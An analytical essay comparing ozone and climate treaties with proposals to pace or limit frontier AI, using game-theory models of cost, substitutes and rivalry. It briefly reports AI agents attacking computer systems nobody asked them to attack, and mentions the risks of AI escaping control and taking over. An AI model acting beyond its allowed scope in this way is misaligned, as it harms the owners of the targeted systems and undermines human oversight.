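# The cost of restraint and the role of substitutes in ozone, climate and AI cooperation

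## Three cases of restraint and the argument that compares them

In 1987 governments agreed to cut back the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and within ten years the rich countries had almost stopped using them. Governments have negotiated over carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since the early 1990s, but the world now emits far more of it than it did then. Both are cases of restraint, in which a state forgoes producing or using something because it harms others or everyone. Artificial intelligence may become another. During 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for limits on how fast or how far the most capable systems advance. People who doubt that states would agree to such limits often say that ozone differed from climate because cheap substitutes existed for the chemicals but not for fossil fuels.

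### Ozone and climate

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine that industry once put into refrigerators, spray cans, foams and solvents. They hardly react with anything near the ground, which made them safe to handle but also lets them drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A single chlorine atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The ozone layer absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, so a thinner layer raises everyone's risk of skin cancer and eye disease, whichever country released the gas. In 1985 British scientists reported that the layer over Antarctica was thinning drastically each spring, a phenomenon known as the "ozone hole".

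About two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and every member of the United Nations has since joined. It required parties to freeze their production and consumption of the main CFCs at 1986 levels and then reduce them in steps, reaching a 50% cut by 1998. Developing countries got ten extra years, and parties could not trade the chemicals with countries that stayed outside. In London in 1990, the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000 and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. In Copenhagen in 1992, they brought the rich countries' deadline forward to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010.

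Climate agreements moved from binding emissions targets to voluntary ones. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 gave industrialised countries legally binding targets that together required their average emissions from 2008 to 2012 to be roughly 5% below 1990 levels. China, India and other developing countries had no targets. The United States signed but never ratified, and Canada withdrew before the period ended. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each country sets its own pledge and submits a new one every five years, with the shared aim of keeping warming well below 2°C. Countries must report on their progress but are not legally obliged to meet their pledges.

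### What restraint on AI could mean

As of December 2026, no treaty limits frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. There are proposals, which differ a good deal in what they would rule out, and companies have taken a few voluntary steps. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) uses the term "capability restraint" for the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it.

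Pacing, the mildest of these, means deliberately developing frontier AI more slowly than possible while people keep using existing models. In July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support international work on the tools that pacing would need. In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used the term to mean moderating when AIs above a specified capability level appear, in one country or worldwide.

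Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, joined the call to slow AI development in September. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) notes that his company was then leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up the building of the next AI (recursive self-improvement), and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each company with the same access as employees, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue under his proposal, but he thought that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels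 of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

In November, Amodei (2026) listed five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The most specific is a "speed limit" on self-improvement, which would bar a company from using a new frontier model to make its successors more capable for a fixed period after training it. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic itself adopted 14 days and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh explains in an investor newsletter that the company may still use the new model for safety and security work during the 14 days.

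Another of the five principles is much stronger. It would let a government agency block the training of a model whose safety and security had not kept up with its capability. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, calls this close to a licence to train. So "pacing" already covers anything from a two-week wait to a veto over training, and Leicht (2026), who is sympathetic to the idea, complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that "no one knows what that means". The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, has tried to define it more precisely. Its proposal would set thresholds in advance for the automation of AI research. If a company crossed one, and only then, the rules would push its resources into spreading the use of AI or making further automation safer.

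Agreed limits on capability are a different kind of rule because they restrict how far AI advances and only indirectly how fast. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, proposed them on November 30, 2026. Labs would agree on thresholds for how capable AI may become relative to people, and none could pass a threshold without first showing adequate safeguards. Development below the threshold would remain unrestricted, and the threshold would rise as safety methods improved. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they also call it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had proposed this measure a week earlier, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). The first threshold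 should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the proposal does not yet forbid anything specific, because Altman and Brockman did not say where that threshold lies, who would check, or what would happen to a lab that ignored it, omissions that Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*.

A compute cap is easier to state. Compute is the processing power that companies use to train and run AI models, and a cap is a legal limit on how much may go into training one model. It does not restrict the running of finished models. A related proposal, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), would instead limit the share of a company's total compute used for research that makes AI more capable, with an independent auditor checking the accounts. In their illustration, a company cuts that research from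 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", a runaway period of AI improving AI, by one year, which they think is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover. Amodei floated a limit on research compute in September, but by November he preferred capability thresholds because, Parekh reports, he thought they would reward a company for making its models safer.

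A full halt forbids training any model more capable than today's, and usually the research that would lead to one. In detailed proposals, the United States and China lead a coalition that tracks AI chips and verifies how their owners use them. Calls for a pause go back to a 2023 open letter. Amodei thought the idea made little sense then, because models were too weak for anyone to learn much from studying them during a pause. He now supports slowing down but still rejects stopping, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build the technology first.

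Even a halt of this kind would leave existing models in use, which makes AI different from the other two cases. Under the ozone treaty, countries stopped using the chemical itself, and a serious climate agreement would have them burn less coal. Under these AI proposals, a state would only forgo or delay improvements that nobody has seen yet.

### Cost of restraint and substitutes

The cost of restraint is how much worse off a state is than if it had not restrained itself, before counting the harm avoided. A substitute does the same job as the restricted thing with less of the harm.

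Suppose a family heats its house with a wood stove for $600 a winter, and the smoke makes the whole street cough. If the family gives up the stove without a replacement, it loses a warm house. If a cleaner boiler would heat the house for $700, it loses $100. If the only alternative is an electric heater that warms one room, the loss falls somewhere in between. The cleaner air is a real benefit, but it is counted separately from these losses, and most of it goes to the neighbours.

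A substitute can therefore matter a great deal even if it costs more than the original. It reduces the cost of restraint from the full value of what is given up to the difference in value between that and the next best option. The substitute may also be partial, like the heater, or not yet ready when the family has to decide, in which case the $700 is a guess.

### The argument

With those definitions, the reasoning that runs from ozone through climate to AI goes like this:

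1. CFCs had cheap substitutes, so giving them up cost states little.
2. That low cost is why states cooperated on ozone.
3. Cutting fossil fuels was costly, and that is why climate cooperation stalled.
4. Restraint on frontier AI forgoes large economic and military benefits.
5. Nothing replaces those benefits.
6. So cooperation to restrain AI will be at least as hard as cooperation on climate.

The first three premises explain two past outcomes by a single factor, and the next two place AI on the same scale. The conclusion also requires two assumptions that people seldom state. The first is that the cost of restraint mainly determines how hard cooperation is, for AI as for pollution. The second is that AI restraint costs at least as much as cutting fossil fuels did, relative to the harm that states expect to avoid. Someone could accept premises 1 to 5 and still reject 6, for instance by holding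 that states will come to fear uncontrolled AI far more than they ever feared warming. Premise 4 also depends heavily on the form of restraint, and is far more plausible for a permanent halt than for a 60-day wait.

Few people state the whole argument. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein gave the best-known version of the first three premises when he compared what the two protocols would cost the United States. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum extended the comparison to AI, calling ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and a misleading model for climate or AI. The commenter cited easy technological substitution, which is premise 1, and two other reasons, a concentrated industry and very few production plants.

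Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a chapter of an AI safety textbook, likewise list "identifiable alternative technologies" as one condition of the ozone treaty's success, next to a clear scientific consensus and money for developing countries. This is a weaker claim than premise 2, which attributes the success to low cost. They also think AI governance faces obstacles that climate governance does not, because AI moves faster, involves more diverse actors and has more immediate competitive stakes. These reasons bring them close to premise 6 but don't concern substitutes, so refuting the argument about substitutes would not by itself show that AI cooperation is easy.

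Statements by those proposing restraint support premise 4. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and OpenAI describes a growing national stake in having the most capable systems. Advocates of pacing would dispute premise 5. When Larsen and Dean move compute from research to customers, they are betting that wider use of existing models has some value as a substitute for better ones.

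Others take the ozone treaty as grounds for hope. Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), a podcast episode with the atmospheric scientist Susan Solomon, presents it as a precedent for dealing with uncontrollable AI. Far fewer nations signed in Montreal in 1987 than the 198 given in the episode's summary. Most countries joined later, many of them once there was a fund to help them. The forum commenter was answering Tom Dlal, who had marked the treaty's 37th anniversary by calling it one of the greatest examples of international cooperation. A reply in the same thread pointed out that AI is a concentrated industry too, with a handful of leading labs, all in one country, which a government could pause for a while fairly easily. The pause would probably have to be short, because by Amodei's estimate, which Parekh relays, American labs are rarely more than six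 to twelve months ahead of China.

Carlsmith is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and more so about international agreement. But in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, he thinks political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world. Frontier AI also needs large amounts of compute from a very specific supply chain, which he sees as a source of leverage. Climate negotiators have never had comparable leverage, since dozens of countries can mine their own coal.

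## How the cost of restraint changes a state's choice

Whether restraint counts as cheap depends on what a state compares its cost with. A state can compare it with the harm it avoids by restraining itself alone, or with the much larger harm it avoids when every state restrains itself. Economists who study environmental treaties use a simple model that separates these two comparisons and gives some odd results about how cheaper substitutes affect cooperation.

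### Three ranges of cost

Suppose n identical states each decide whether to restrain themselves. Restraint costs a state c and gives every state, itself included, a benefit b in avoided harm. Cutting emissions of CFCs or carbon dioxide roughly fits this description, since these gases spread around the globe and do damage far from their source.

If z other states restrain, a state gets bz if it carries on as before and b(z + 1) − c if it restrains too. Restraining changes its payoff by b − c whatever z is, so its best choice does not depend on what the others do. Each state gets nb − c if all n states restrain and zero if none does.

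States restrain on their own when c is below b, face a prisoner's dilemma when c is between b and nb, and have no reason to restrain when c is above nb. Suppose there are ten states and b = 3. At c = 2, a state that restrains alone gains 1, so every state restrains without any agreement and each ends up with 28. At c = 20, a state that restrains alone loses 17, and even when the other nine restrain, the tenth gets 27 by staying out and only 10 by joining in. This is a prisoner's dilemma because each state does better by not restraining, whatever the others do, even though all ten would gain 10 each by restraining together. At c = 40, each state would lose 10 even if all ten restrained.

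Sunstein argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that the United States stood to lose so much from a thinner ozone layer that it would have gained by making the ozone treaty's required cuts alone. The treaty therefore did not present it with a prisoner's dilemma. Under the Kyoto Protocol, by contrast, some of the most influential estimates of the time implied that the United States would have lost more than it gained even if every party had complied. Sunstein nevertheless thinks that climate change itself may be a prisoner's dilemma, and that a better-designed treaty would benefit the world.

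*A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) likewise holds that every industrial country would have wanted to ban CFCs even if no other country did, because the benefit was so large relative to the cost. If that is right, the second premise of the argument from ozone to AI needs correcting. The rich countries were in the easy range because c was low relative to b, not just because substitutes were cheap. Even with a more expensive substitute, they would have been in that range if the ban prevented enough skin cancers. States in that range are hardly cooperating, since each does what it would have done anyway. On Barrett's account, the hard part of the treaty was bringing in poorer countries and stopping production from moving to countries outside it.

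### Agreements that enforce themselves

States in a prisoner's dilemma would like a binding agreement, but no court can force a sovereign state to join a treaty or stay in it. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, asked which agreements could survive without such enforcement. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) sets out two conditions that these agreements must meet: no member can do better by leaving (internal stability), and no outsider can do better by joining (external stability). Members choose what is best for their group, while each outsider chooses what is best for itself. Barrett found that when many countries share a resource, agreements of this kind can do little to improve on having no agreement.

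FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, worked through an early version of the model with ten countries. Each country chooses how much pollution to cut, and every further cut costs more than the last. Without an agreement, the countries' net benefits total 38,000. Full cooperation would raise the total to 200,000, but only three countries sign, which raises it to 57,200. A fourth country stays out because it would earn 5,600 as a member and already earns 6,200 as an outsider. The number that sign is three however expensive the cuts are. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) still gives three as the maximum in the standard version of the model.

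In the simpler model with b and c, where states either restrain or don't, the size of the stable group does depend on cost. Barrett derived the rule in a 1998 paper. If k states sign and all of them restrain, each gets kb − c, which is positive only if k is larger than c/b. The size of the stable group is therefore the smallest whole number above c/b.

At c = 20 and b = 3, c/b is about 6.7, so seven states sign. Each member gets 21 − 20 = 1. No member leaves, because the other six would then each bear a cost of 20 for a benefit of 18, so they would stop too and the state that left would get nothing. An eighth state stays out because it already gets 21 and would get only 24 − 20 = 4 by joining. The seven members gain 7 between them and the three outsiders gain 63, for a total of 70, compared with 100 under full cooperation.

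States deal with each other year after year, so they can punish a cheat by ending their own restraint. If they could commit to doing that forever, almost any number of them could sustain full cooperation, provided they cared enough about the future. FAO calculates that in the model with rising costs, it is enough for them to value next year's gains at half of this year's. But states can renegotiate. Suppose one of the ten states cheats, and the others demand that it make amends by restraining alone for a while. Each of the other nine gets 3 during the punishment, but would get 10 if they forgave the cheat and resumed full cooperation. They would rather forgive, and a state considering cheating knows this, so the threat doesn't deter it. With seven states, each would get only 1 by forgiving, less than the 3 it gets during the punishment, so the threat is credible. Seven is again the largest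 number that can sustain full cooperation at this cost.

### When restraint gets cheaper

Suppose a better substitute lowers c from 20 to 8. Since c/b is now about 2.7, the stable group shrinks from seven states to three. Each member again gains 1 and each of the seven outsiders gets 9, for a total of 66. Full cooperation would now be worth 220, so the shortfall has grown from 30 to 154. The world is also slightly worse off than it was when c was 20.

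| Cost of restraint (c) | States that restrain | Total gain | Total gain if all ten restrain | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10, without a treaty | 280 | 280 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 52 | 260 | 208 |
| 8 | 3 | 66 | 220 | 154 |
| 14 | 5 | 80 | 160 | 80 |
| 20 | 7 | 70 | 100 | 30 |
| 28 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The group shrinks because a lower cost of restraint weakens the threat that the agreement will collapse if a member leaves. At c = 20, the agreement collapses if one of its seven members leaves. At c = 8, the remaining six would still benefit from restraint, and everyone knows they would continue. A member that leaves loses 3 in benefit but saves 8 in cost, so states keep leaving until only three remain, when one more departure would end the agreement. At c = 28, all ten states sign, but each gains only 2. This pattern underlies Barrett's conclusion that the international system can sustain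 global cooperation only when there is little to gain from it.

Hong and Karp (2012), in *International Environmental Agreements with Mixed Strategies and Investment*, give a starker example with twenty countries. Investment in technology cuts the cost of restraint from 5.99b to 1.005b, and membership in the agreement falls from six countries to two. The total gain drops from about 84b to 38b, even before subtracting the cost of the investment. A planner acting for the whole world would therefore not develop the technology.

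This result is not a reason to stop working on substitutes, because it depends on particular assumptions and economists have found several ways to reverse it. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and international environmental agreements*, traced it to the shape of the cost curve. Earlier models had all assumed that the cost of each further cut rises ever more steeply. This is often false when a country has more than one technology available, because the cost may climb and then level off when the country switches to the next technology. With such curves, a fall in costs can enlarge the group, even to include every state.

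Hong and Karp reversed the result in a different way, by assuming that each state joins with some probability because it cannot be sure who else will. That probability approaches one as c falls towards b, but it is high only when c is extremely close to b. In the ten-state example, each state is more likely than not to join only when c is below about 3.05, and for most costs above that, fewer states join than in the original model.

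Laboratory experiments, in which volunteers play the part of states for money, have had mixed results. *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, by Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm, confirmed that few players join a group whose rules make members do what is best for the group as a whole. But in the experiment in *Voluntary Public Goods Provision, Coalition Formation, and Uncertainty*, groups grew when the benefits were higher, the opposite of what the theory predicts.

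The threshold at c = b is a much more robust finding than the shrinking group, because it doesn't depend on how groups form. When c is below b, a state gains from restraint even if no other state restrains. At c = 3.1, two of the ten states sign a treaty. At c = 2.9, all ten restrain and no treaty is necessary. In the basic model, a cheaper substitute therefore reliably increases participation only if it brings c below b, and a smaller improvement may achieve little.

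States could pay for research that lowers the cost of restraint. *Can a focus on breakthrough technologies improve the performance of international environmental agreements?* (Hoel and de Zeeuw, 2009) shows that they may do so even without a treaty. If ten states with b = 3 need research to bring c down to 3, they can afford to spend up to 270 in total on it. Each pays its share because the research would otherwise fall short and nobody would adopt the result. But it is equally stable for no state to pay, since no state gains by being the only one to contribute. States would therefore still have to coordinate on funding the research, but they would not have to persuade each other to accept a loss.

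### Rivalry between two states

Barrett's pessimism applies to agreements among many states. If there are only two states and c lies between b and 2b, the smallest whole number above c/b is two, so both sign. *International Cooperation and the International Commons* describes the difference between a two-player and a three-player prisoner's dilemma as "huge". This ought to encourage advocates of AI restraint, whose detailed proposals usually begin with the United States and China. An agreement between two states avoids the free-riding by nearly 200 countries that a climate treaty has to deal with.

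The model so far leaves out rivalry. A state that restrains alone bears the cost c and gets b, and the other state's gain does it no harm. But if the two states are military or commercial rivals, one state's restraint may give the other an advantage at the restraining state's expense. When only one state restrains, it loses a further amount r, the rivalry loss, and the other gains r. When both restrain or neither does, neither state gains or loses r.

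If the other state restrains, a state gets 2b − c by restraining and b + r by carrying on. If the other carries on, it gets b − c − r by restraining and zero by carrying on. Either way, restraint is the better choice only if b is greater than c + r. Yet both states gain from mutual restraint whenever 2b is greater than c, however large r is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that b = 3, r = 5 and c = 0. The substitute is perfect in the sense that two states lose nothing if both use it.

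| | B restrains | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets −2, B gets 8 |
| **A carries on** | A gets 8, B gets −2 | A gets 0, B gets 0 |

Each state does better by carrying on, whatever the other does, so both end up with zero when they could have had 6. A perfect substitute therefore does not necessarily end the dilemma. For example, an AI system could be as good as the one it replaced at medicine, programming and office work and still lose a contest against it. A substitute removes the whole problem only if it also matches the original in competition, which would lower both r and c.

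For CFCs, r was probably small, because having more products such as spray cans did not make a country stronger than its neighbours. There was some commercial rivalry, since a country that restrained itself early could lose business to producers elsewhere. Barrett calls this movement of output to non-participants "trade leakage". The restraining country loses sales, and part of the pollution continues elsewhere. The treaty's trade restrictions dealt with much of this leakage, and the treaty also put competing firms on an equal footing, as Dugoua (2023) notes in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*.

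For AI, r may be much larger, because part of the value of a more capable system comes from being ahead. A state whose models find software flaws faster than its rival's can repair them has an advantage that would disappear if both had equally good models, or equally limited ones. Amodei's objection to a full halt, that authoritarian states might build the technology first, is about r and has no direct bearing on c. People who say that AI restraint is too costly often don't distinguish between the two, although a treaty that both sides keep would remove r and leave c unchanged.

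The size of r also depends on the kind of restraint and on who is ahead. A rival has little time to exploit a 60-day wait. A state with a secure one-year lead could pause for a few months and stay ahead, but if its rival were only weeks behind, the same pause might lose it the lead. Estimates of the military stakes that assume a permanent unilateral halt are therefore of little use for judging pacing.

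Barrett's encouraging result for two states still holds under rivalry, but only if each can see what the other does. If one openly left the treaty, the other would resume development and both payoffs would return to zero, so neither has a reason to leave. But in the illustration, a state that only pretends to restrain itself gets 8 instead of 6 until its rival finds out, and the rival gets −2 in the meantime. A larger r increases both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated. Barrett's model of participation assumes that everyone can observe everyone's actions and that members comply. Those assumptions caused few problems for CFCs, but an AI treaty would depend on making them true.

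The prospects for cooperation are better if the benefit depends on both states restraining. The model adds up the benefits of each state's restraint separately, which suits gases, since half the emissions do roughly half the damage. But a single reckless developer might be enough to let an AI escape control and harm everyone, in which case restraint by only one of two states would protect nobody. Suppose the states get the benefit of 6 only if both restrain, with c = 0 and r = 5 as before. A state whose rival restrains now gets 6 by restraining and only 5 by carrying on, so it restrains. If its rival carries on, it carries on too. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each side mainly needs assurance that the other will restrain. But mutual restraint, the better outcome, is stable here only because 6 is greater than 5. If leaders think winning the race is worth more than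 avoiding the danger, the game is a prisoner's dilemma again.

### What the model leaves out

Real states differ in how much they suffer from the same pollution, and those that could cut most cheaply may gain least from doing so. Finus (2004), in *International Cooperation to Resolve International Pollution Problems*, mentions studies suggesting that Russia might benefit from a warmer climate. So c can be below b for one state and above nb for another, and a single treaty has to attract both. Payments can help, but they create their own free-rider problem, because each rich country would prefer the others to pay. Differences between states don't automatically produce bigger treaties. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* cites work by Pavlova and de Zeeuw in which large stable groups appear only if they include countries that contribute little to the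 common good.

States also do not know b, c or r when they decide. They act on estimates, so a government that wrongly believes restraint would be ruinous will act as if it were. Sunstein's comparison of the two protocols is therefore about perceived costs and does not depend on any particular forecast being right. The uncertainty is greater for AI, because c is the value of systems that nobody has built yet.

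Trade penalties change the results more than anything else on this list. Suppose members of a large agreement penalize any state that stays out. An outsider that joins takes on a net cost of c − b, so it will join if the penalty is larger than that. The penalty must exceed 17 when c = 20, but only 5 when c = 8. With penalties, lowering c therefore helps participation well before c falls below b, which is the opposite of what happened without them. Substitutes and trade restrictions may therefore have made each other more effective in the ozone treaty.

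Penalties have to be credible, though, and they usually hurt the countries that impose them. Barrett thinks the threat was credible for ozone mainly because members had their own reasons to stop trade leakage, the movement of production to countries outside the treaty. He doubts the method would work for climate. Making almost anything releases greenhouse gases, so the penalties would have to cover almost all trade, and it is virtually impossible to work out the emissions from making each product.

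Finally, c is fixed in the model, but the cost of giving up a technology changes as people look for alternatives. Dugoua argues that a modest first treaty can prompt research that makes the next one cheaper. But expecting a treaty can also discourage investment. Harstad points out that a country that has already invested in clean energy can cut emissions cheaply, so it tends to get a stricter limit in the next round of talks. Countries that foresee this invest less beforehand, and a treaty lasting only a few years can leave everyone worse off than no treaty. His remedy is a longer agreement with tighter limits, which gives countries time and a reason to invest.

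## What the Montreal and Kyoto protocols were expected to cost

Sunstein's comparison of the two protocols gives US figures for b and c. He claims that American officials and senators had a rough sense of these magnitudes and acted on it.

| Billions of dollars | US, if all parties comply | US, if it complies alone | World |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Montreal:** benefit | 3,575 | 1,373 | 1,131 |
| cost | 21 | 21 | 235 |
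| net | +3,554 | +1,352 | about +900 |
| **Kyoto:** benefit | 12 | 0 | 96 |
| cost | 325 | 325 | 338 |
| net | −313 | −325 | −242 |

The American ozone figures are in 1985 dollars and the Kyoto figures in 1990 dollars.

### Where the figures come from

The American ozone figures come from the *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), which the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) prepared for the rule that put the treaty into effect. EPA assumed that without controls the use of CFCs would grow by about 4% a year until 2000 and then 2.5% a year until 2050. It projected that half the ozone layer would disappear by 2100 and that about 3.7 million more Americans born before 2075 would die of skin cancer. EPA valued each avoided death at $3 million and discounted the future at 2% a year, so that a benefit counts for about 2% less with each year of delay. Avoided deaths make up $3,440 billion of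 the $3,575 billion in benefits, and avoided damage to crops, fish and plastics adds little.

To estimate the cost, engineers priced the ways of replacing CFCs, recycling them or doing without them. EPA then added up the extra resources that industry would need to supply equivalent goods. The $21 billion is the total up to 2075 if industry adapts quickly. If it adapts slowly, the total is $40 billion, a figure that Sunstein does not use.

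His world figures for ozone build on a 1997 Canadian study. They appear to show the world gaining less than a third of what the United States gains, because the Canadian and American studies used different methods. The Canadian figures stop at 2060, include only 333,500 avoided skin cancer deaths worldwide, and work out at about $1 million per death. We therefore can't use the table to determine what share of the world's gain went to Americans.

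The Kyoto figures come from *Warming the World* (2000), by the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer. A country that emitted less than its target allowed could sell the difference as permits, so the American cost depended heavily on who could trade. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated it at $91 billion with worldwide trade, $325 billion with trade among the industrialised countries that had targets, and $852 billion with no effective trade. Counting the money that Eastern Europe would earn from permits reduces the world's net loss from $242 billion to about $120 billion.

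The Kyoto Protocol's expected benefits were small because it set modest targets for rich countries and none for China or India, so it was expected to reduce warming by only 0.03°C by 2100. The figure of zero benefits from acting alone is Sunstein's own rough assumption.

Other forecasts for Kyoto varied even more. In an early analysis, the Clinton administration estimated that the treaty would add $70 to $110 to a family's yearly energy bill, while an industry-funded study predicted a yearly cost of $2,700 per household. Sunstein considers the second figure wildly inflated, but it got a lot of publicity.

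### How much dearer CFC control could have been

For ozone, the expected benefit to the United States of acting alone (b) was $1,373 billion and the cost (c) was $21 billion, so it stood to gain $1,352 billion even if every other country carried on as before. Participation by the others would add $2,202 billion to that gain. For Kyoto, b was about zero, and even if every party complied, the United States would pay $325 billion for a benefit of $12 billion.

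If the United States had acted alone, it would mostly have delayed the loss of ozone. According to the projections Sunstein cites, the ozone layer would be 15.7% thinner by 2050 without controls and 10.4% thinner if only the United States acted. By 2100, the losses would be 50% and 49%. The true gap in 2100 might have been wider, because EPA's model could not show losses above 50%.

CFC control would have had to cost 65 times as much as estimated before acting alone stopped being worthwhile, and still 34 times as much using EPA's higher estimate of $40 billion.

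These margins are large enough to separate two explanations that the comparison combines, that CFCs were cheap to give up and that Americans had a great deal to gain from giving them up. Suppose the two treaties had swapped costs. If CFC controls had cost $325 billion, the United States would still have gained about $1 trillion by acting alone. If Kyoto had cost $21 billion, the United States would still have lost $9 billion, even if every party had complied. On these figures, the size of the benefit determined whether each treaty was worthwhile for the United States, which is further evidence against the premise that states cooperated on ozone because it was cheap.

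However, the result depends on the discount rate. Many of the deaths that EPA counted would occur decades later, and discounting them at 2% a year preserves much of their value. Sunstein, citing the economist Stephen DeCanio, concedes that such a low rate suggests some altruism towards future generations, though only of Americans. When EPA used 6% instead, the value of the deaths avoided by the treaty was still about 12 times its cost. But Kyoto's estimated cost was about 15 times that of CFC control, so at 6% an ozone treaty as expensive as Kyoto would probably have failed a cost-benefit test.

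The margin for acting alone would have been even smaller. If acting alone brought the same share of the treaty's benefit at a 6% discount rate as at 2%, its benefit would have been between four and five times its cost. That share might be somewhat higher at 6%, since the benefits of acting alone come earlier. So only a government less patient than EPA assumed would have needed the cost to be low.

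The deeper cuts also returned less per dollar than the first ones. EPA estimated that a worldwide freeze on CFCs at 1986 levels would bring $3,314 billion in benefits for $7 billion. Going from the freeze to the treaty's full terms would add $261 billion in benefits for another $14 billion. The added benefits were still about 19 times the added cost, compared with about 170 times for the treaty as a whole.

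### Whether Kyoto's benefits were really so small

In *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*, Orszag, then director of the Congressional Budget Office, and Dinan, its senior adviser on climate policy, object to how the comparison estimates climate damage. They point out that Nordhaus and Boyer used experts' guesses about the probability of losing a quarter of the world's income, and in effect treated this risk as a much smaller but certain loss. Orszag and Dinan suggest treating emission cuts as insurance, which people buy even though they expect to pay more in premiums than they get back.

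For Kyoto to pay for itself, the American benefit would have had to be 27 times larger, or about 8 times larger with worldwide permit trading. If a treaty prevented most of the warming, a real chance of catastrophe could make its benefit that much larger. That argument is weaker for Kyoto, which would have changed the temperature by 0.03°C, unless Kyoto was going to lead to something stronger.

Magraw worked for the US government during most of the period and later ran an environmental law centre. In *The Worst of Times, or "It Wouldn't Be Cool"*, he argues that American compliance with Kyoto could have been worth far more than its direct effect on the climate. Developing countries had refused to accept binding targets until rich countries showed that they would cut their own emissions, so American compliance might have helped to bring in China and India. Magraw also argues that nobody can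 put a price on much of what climate change threatens, such as cultures and religious practices. He calls cost-benefit analyses of Kyoto "so speculative and incomplete as to be meaningless".

These are good reasons not to use the figures to decide whether the United States should have ratified Kyoto. They are weaker objections to Sunstein's explanation of why it didn't, because that explanation only requires officials to have believed something like those figures.

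Orszag and Dinan also show that the estimated damage varies widely by country. Warming of 2.5°C would cost India 4.9% of its output and Europe 2.8%, but the United States only 0.45% and China 0.22%. Russia would gain slightly. The United States and China, the two largest emitters, thus had little reason to act out of self-interest. Sunstein proposed bringing China into a global permit market by giving it a generous allocation of permits to sell. Orszag and Dinan note that this would improve the deal for China at the expense of the United States.

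### Whether officials acted on the numbers

Magraw also denies that any generally accepted cost-benefit analysis strongly influenced American policy on Kyoto. He blames a Congress hostile to regulation, a Bush administration that disliked multilateral agreements and had close ties to the oil industry, and a Senate that rarely approved environmental treaties. President Bush reportedly replied "It wouldn't be cool" when one of his staff asked why he would not sign Kyoto.

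But several of these reasons apply only after 2001. In 1997, with a Democrat in the White House, the Senate voted 95–0 against accepting any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or that set limits for developed countries but not for developing countries over the same period. The resolution mentioned job losses and higher energy costs. Even if no senator had read Nordhaus and Boyer, the vote fits Sunstein's account fairly well.

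Grundmann (2012), in *Ozone Histories of Convenience*, makes a similar complaint about Sunstein's account of ozone. In Grundmann's version, a coalition of scientists and officials from EPA, NASA and the State Department pushed for strict controls and overcame resistance from the White House. American producers, already regulated at home, wanted their European competitors regulated too. Grundmann relies mainly on a book by Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Yet Sunstein relies on the same book for the claim that a cost-benefit study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers was a "major break". The study found that preventing deaths from skin cancer was worth far more than CFC controls would cost, by either industry's or EPA's estimate.

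Both accounts can be true. The coalition may have brought the question to the president, and the study may then have helped settle the dispute between EPA and a sceptical budget office. But the final figures in the table cannot have persuaded anyone to sign, because EPA published them in August 1988, eleven months after the signing in Montreal.

The United States mostly didn't act alone, which is a further problem for the claim that it would have gained by doing so. In 1978 it banned CFCs in most spray cans without waiting for other countries, and this cost little. But it left most other uses largely unregulated for the next ten years, and in 1986 and 1987 production was growing faster than EPA had expected. In 1982, some American delegates said they would not have supported the spray-can ban if they had known in 1977 what they had since learned. The estimates that made acting alone look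 so attractive came when a treaty was already within reach. They show what the United States could have gained by acting alone, but not that it would have done so.

### Penalties abroad and losers at home

Figures for the United States do not explain why nearly every other country joined the ozone treaty. Barrett, whose book supplied Sunstein's ozone figures, gives more weight to enforcement and to the treaty's trade restrictions, which had no counterpart in Kyoto. On EPA's figures, the United States needed no threat to join the ozone treaty, but a country that expected little benefit, or hoped to take over the business that others gave up, might well have needed one. The two explanations are compatible because they mostly apply to different countries.

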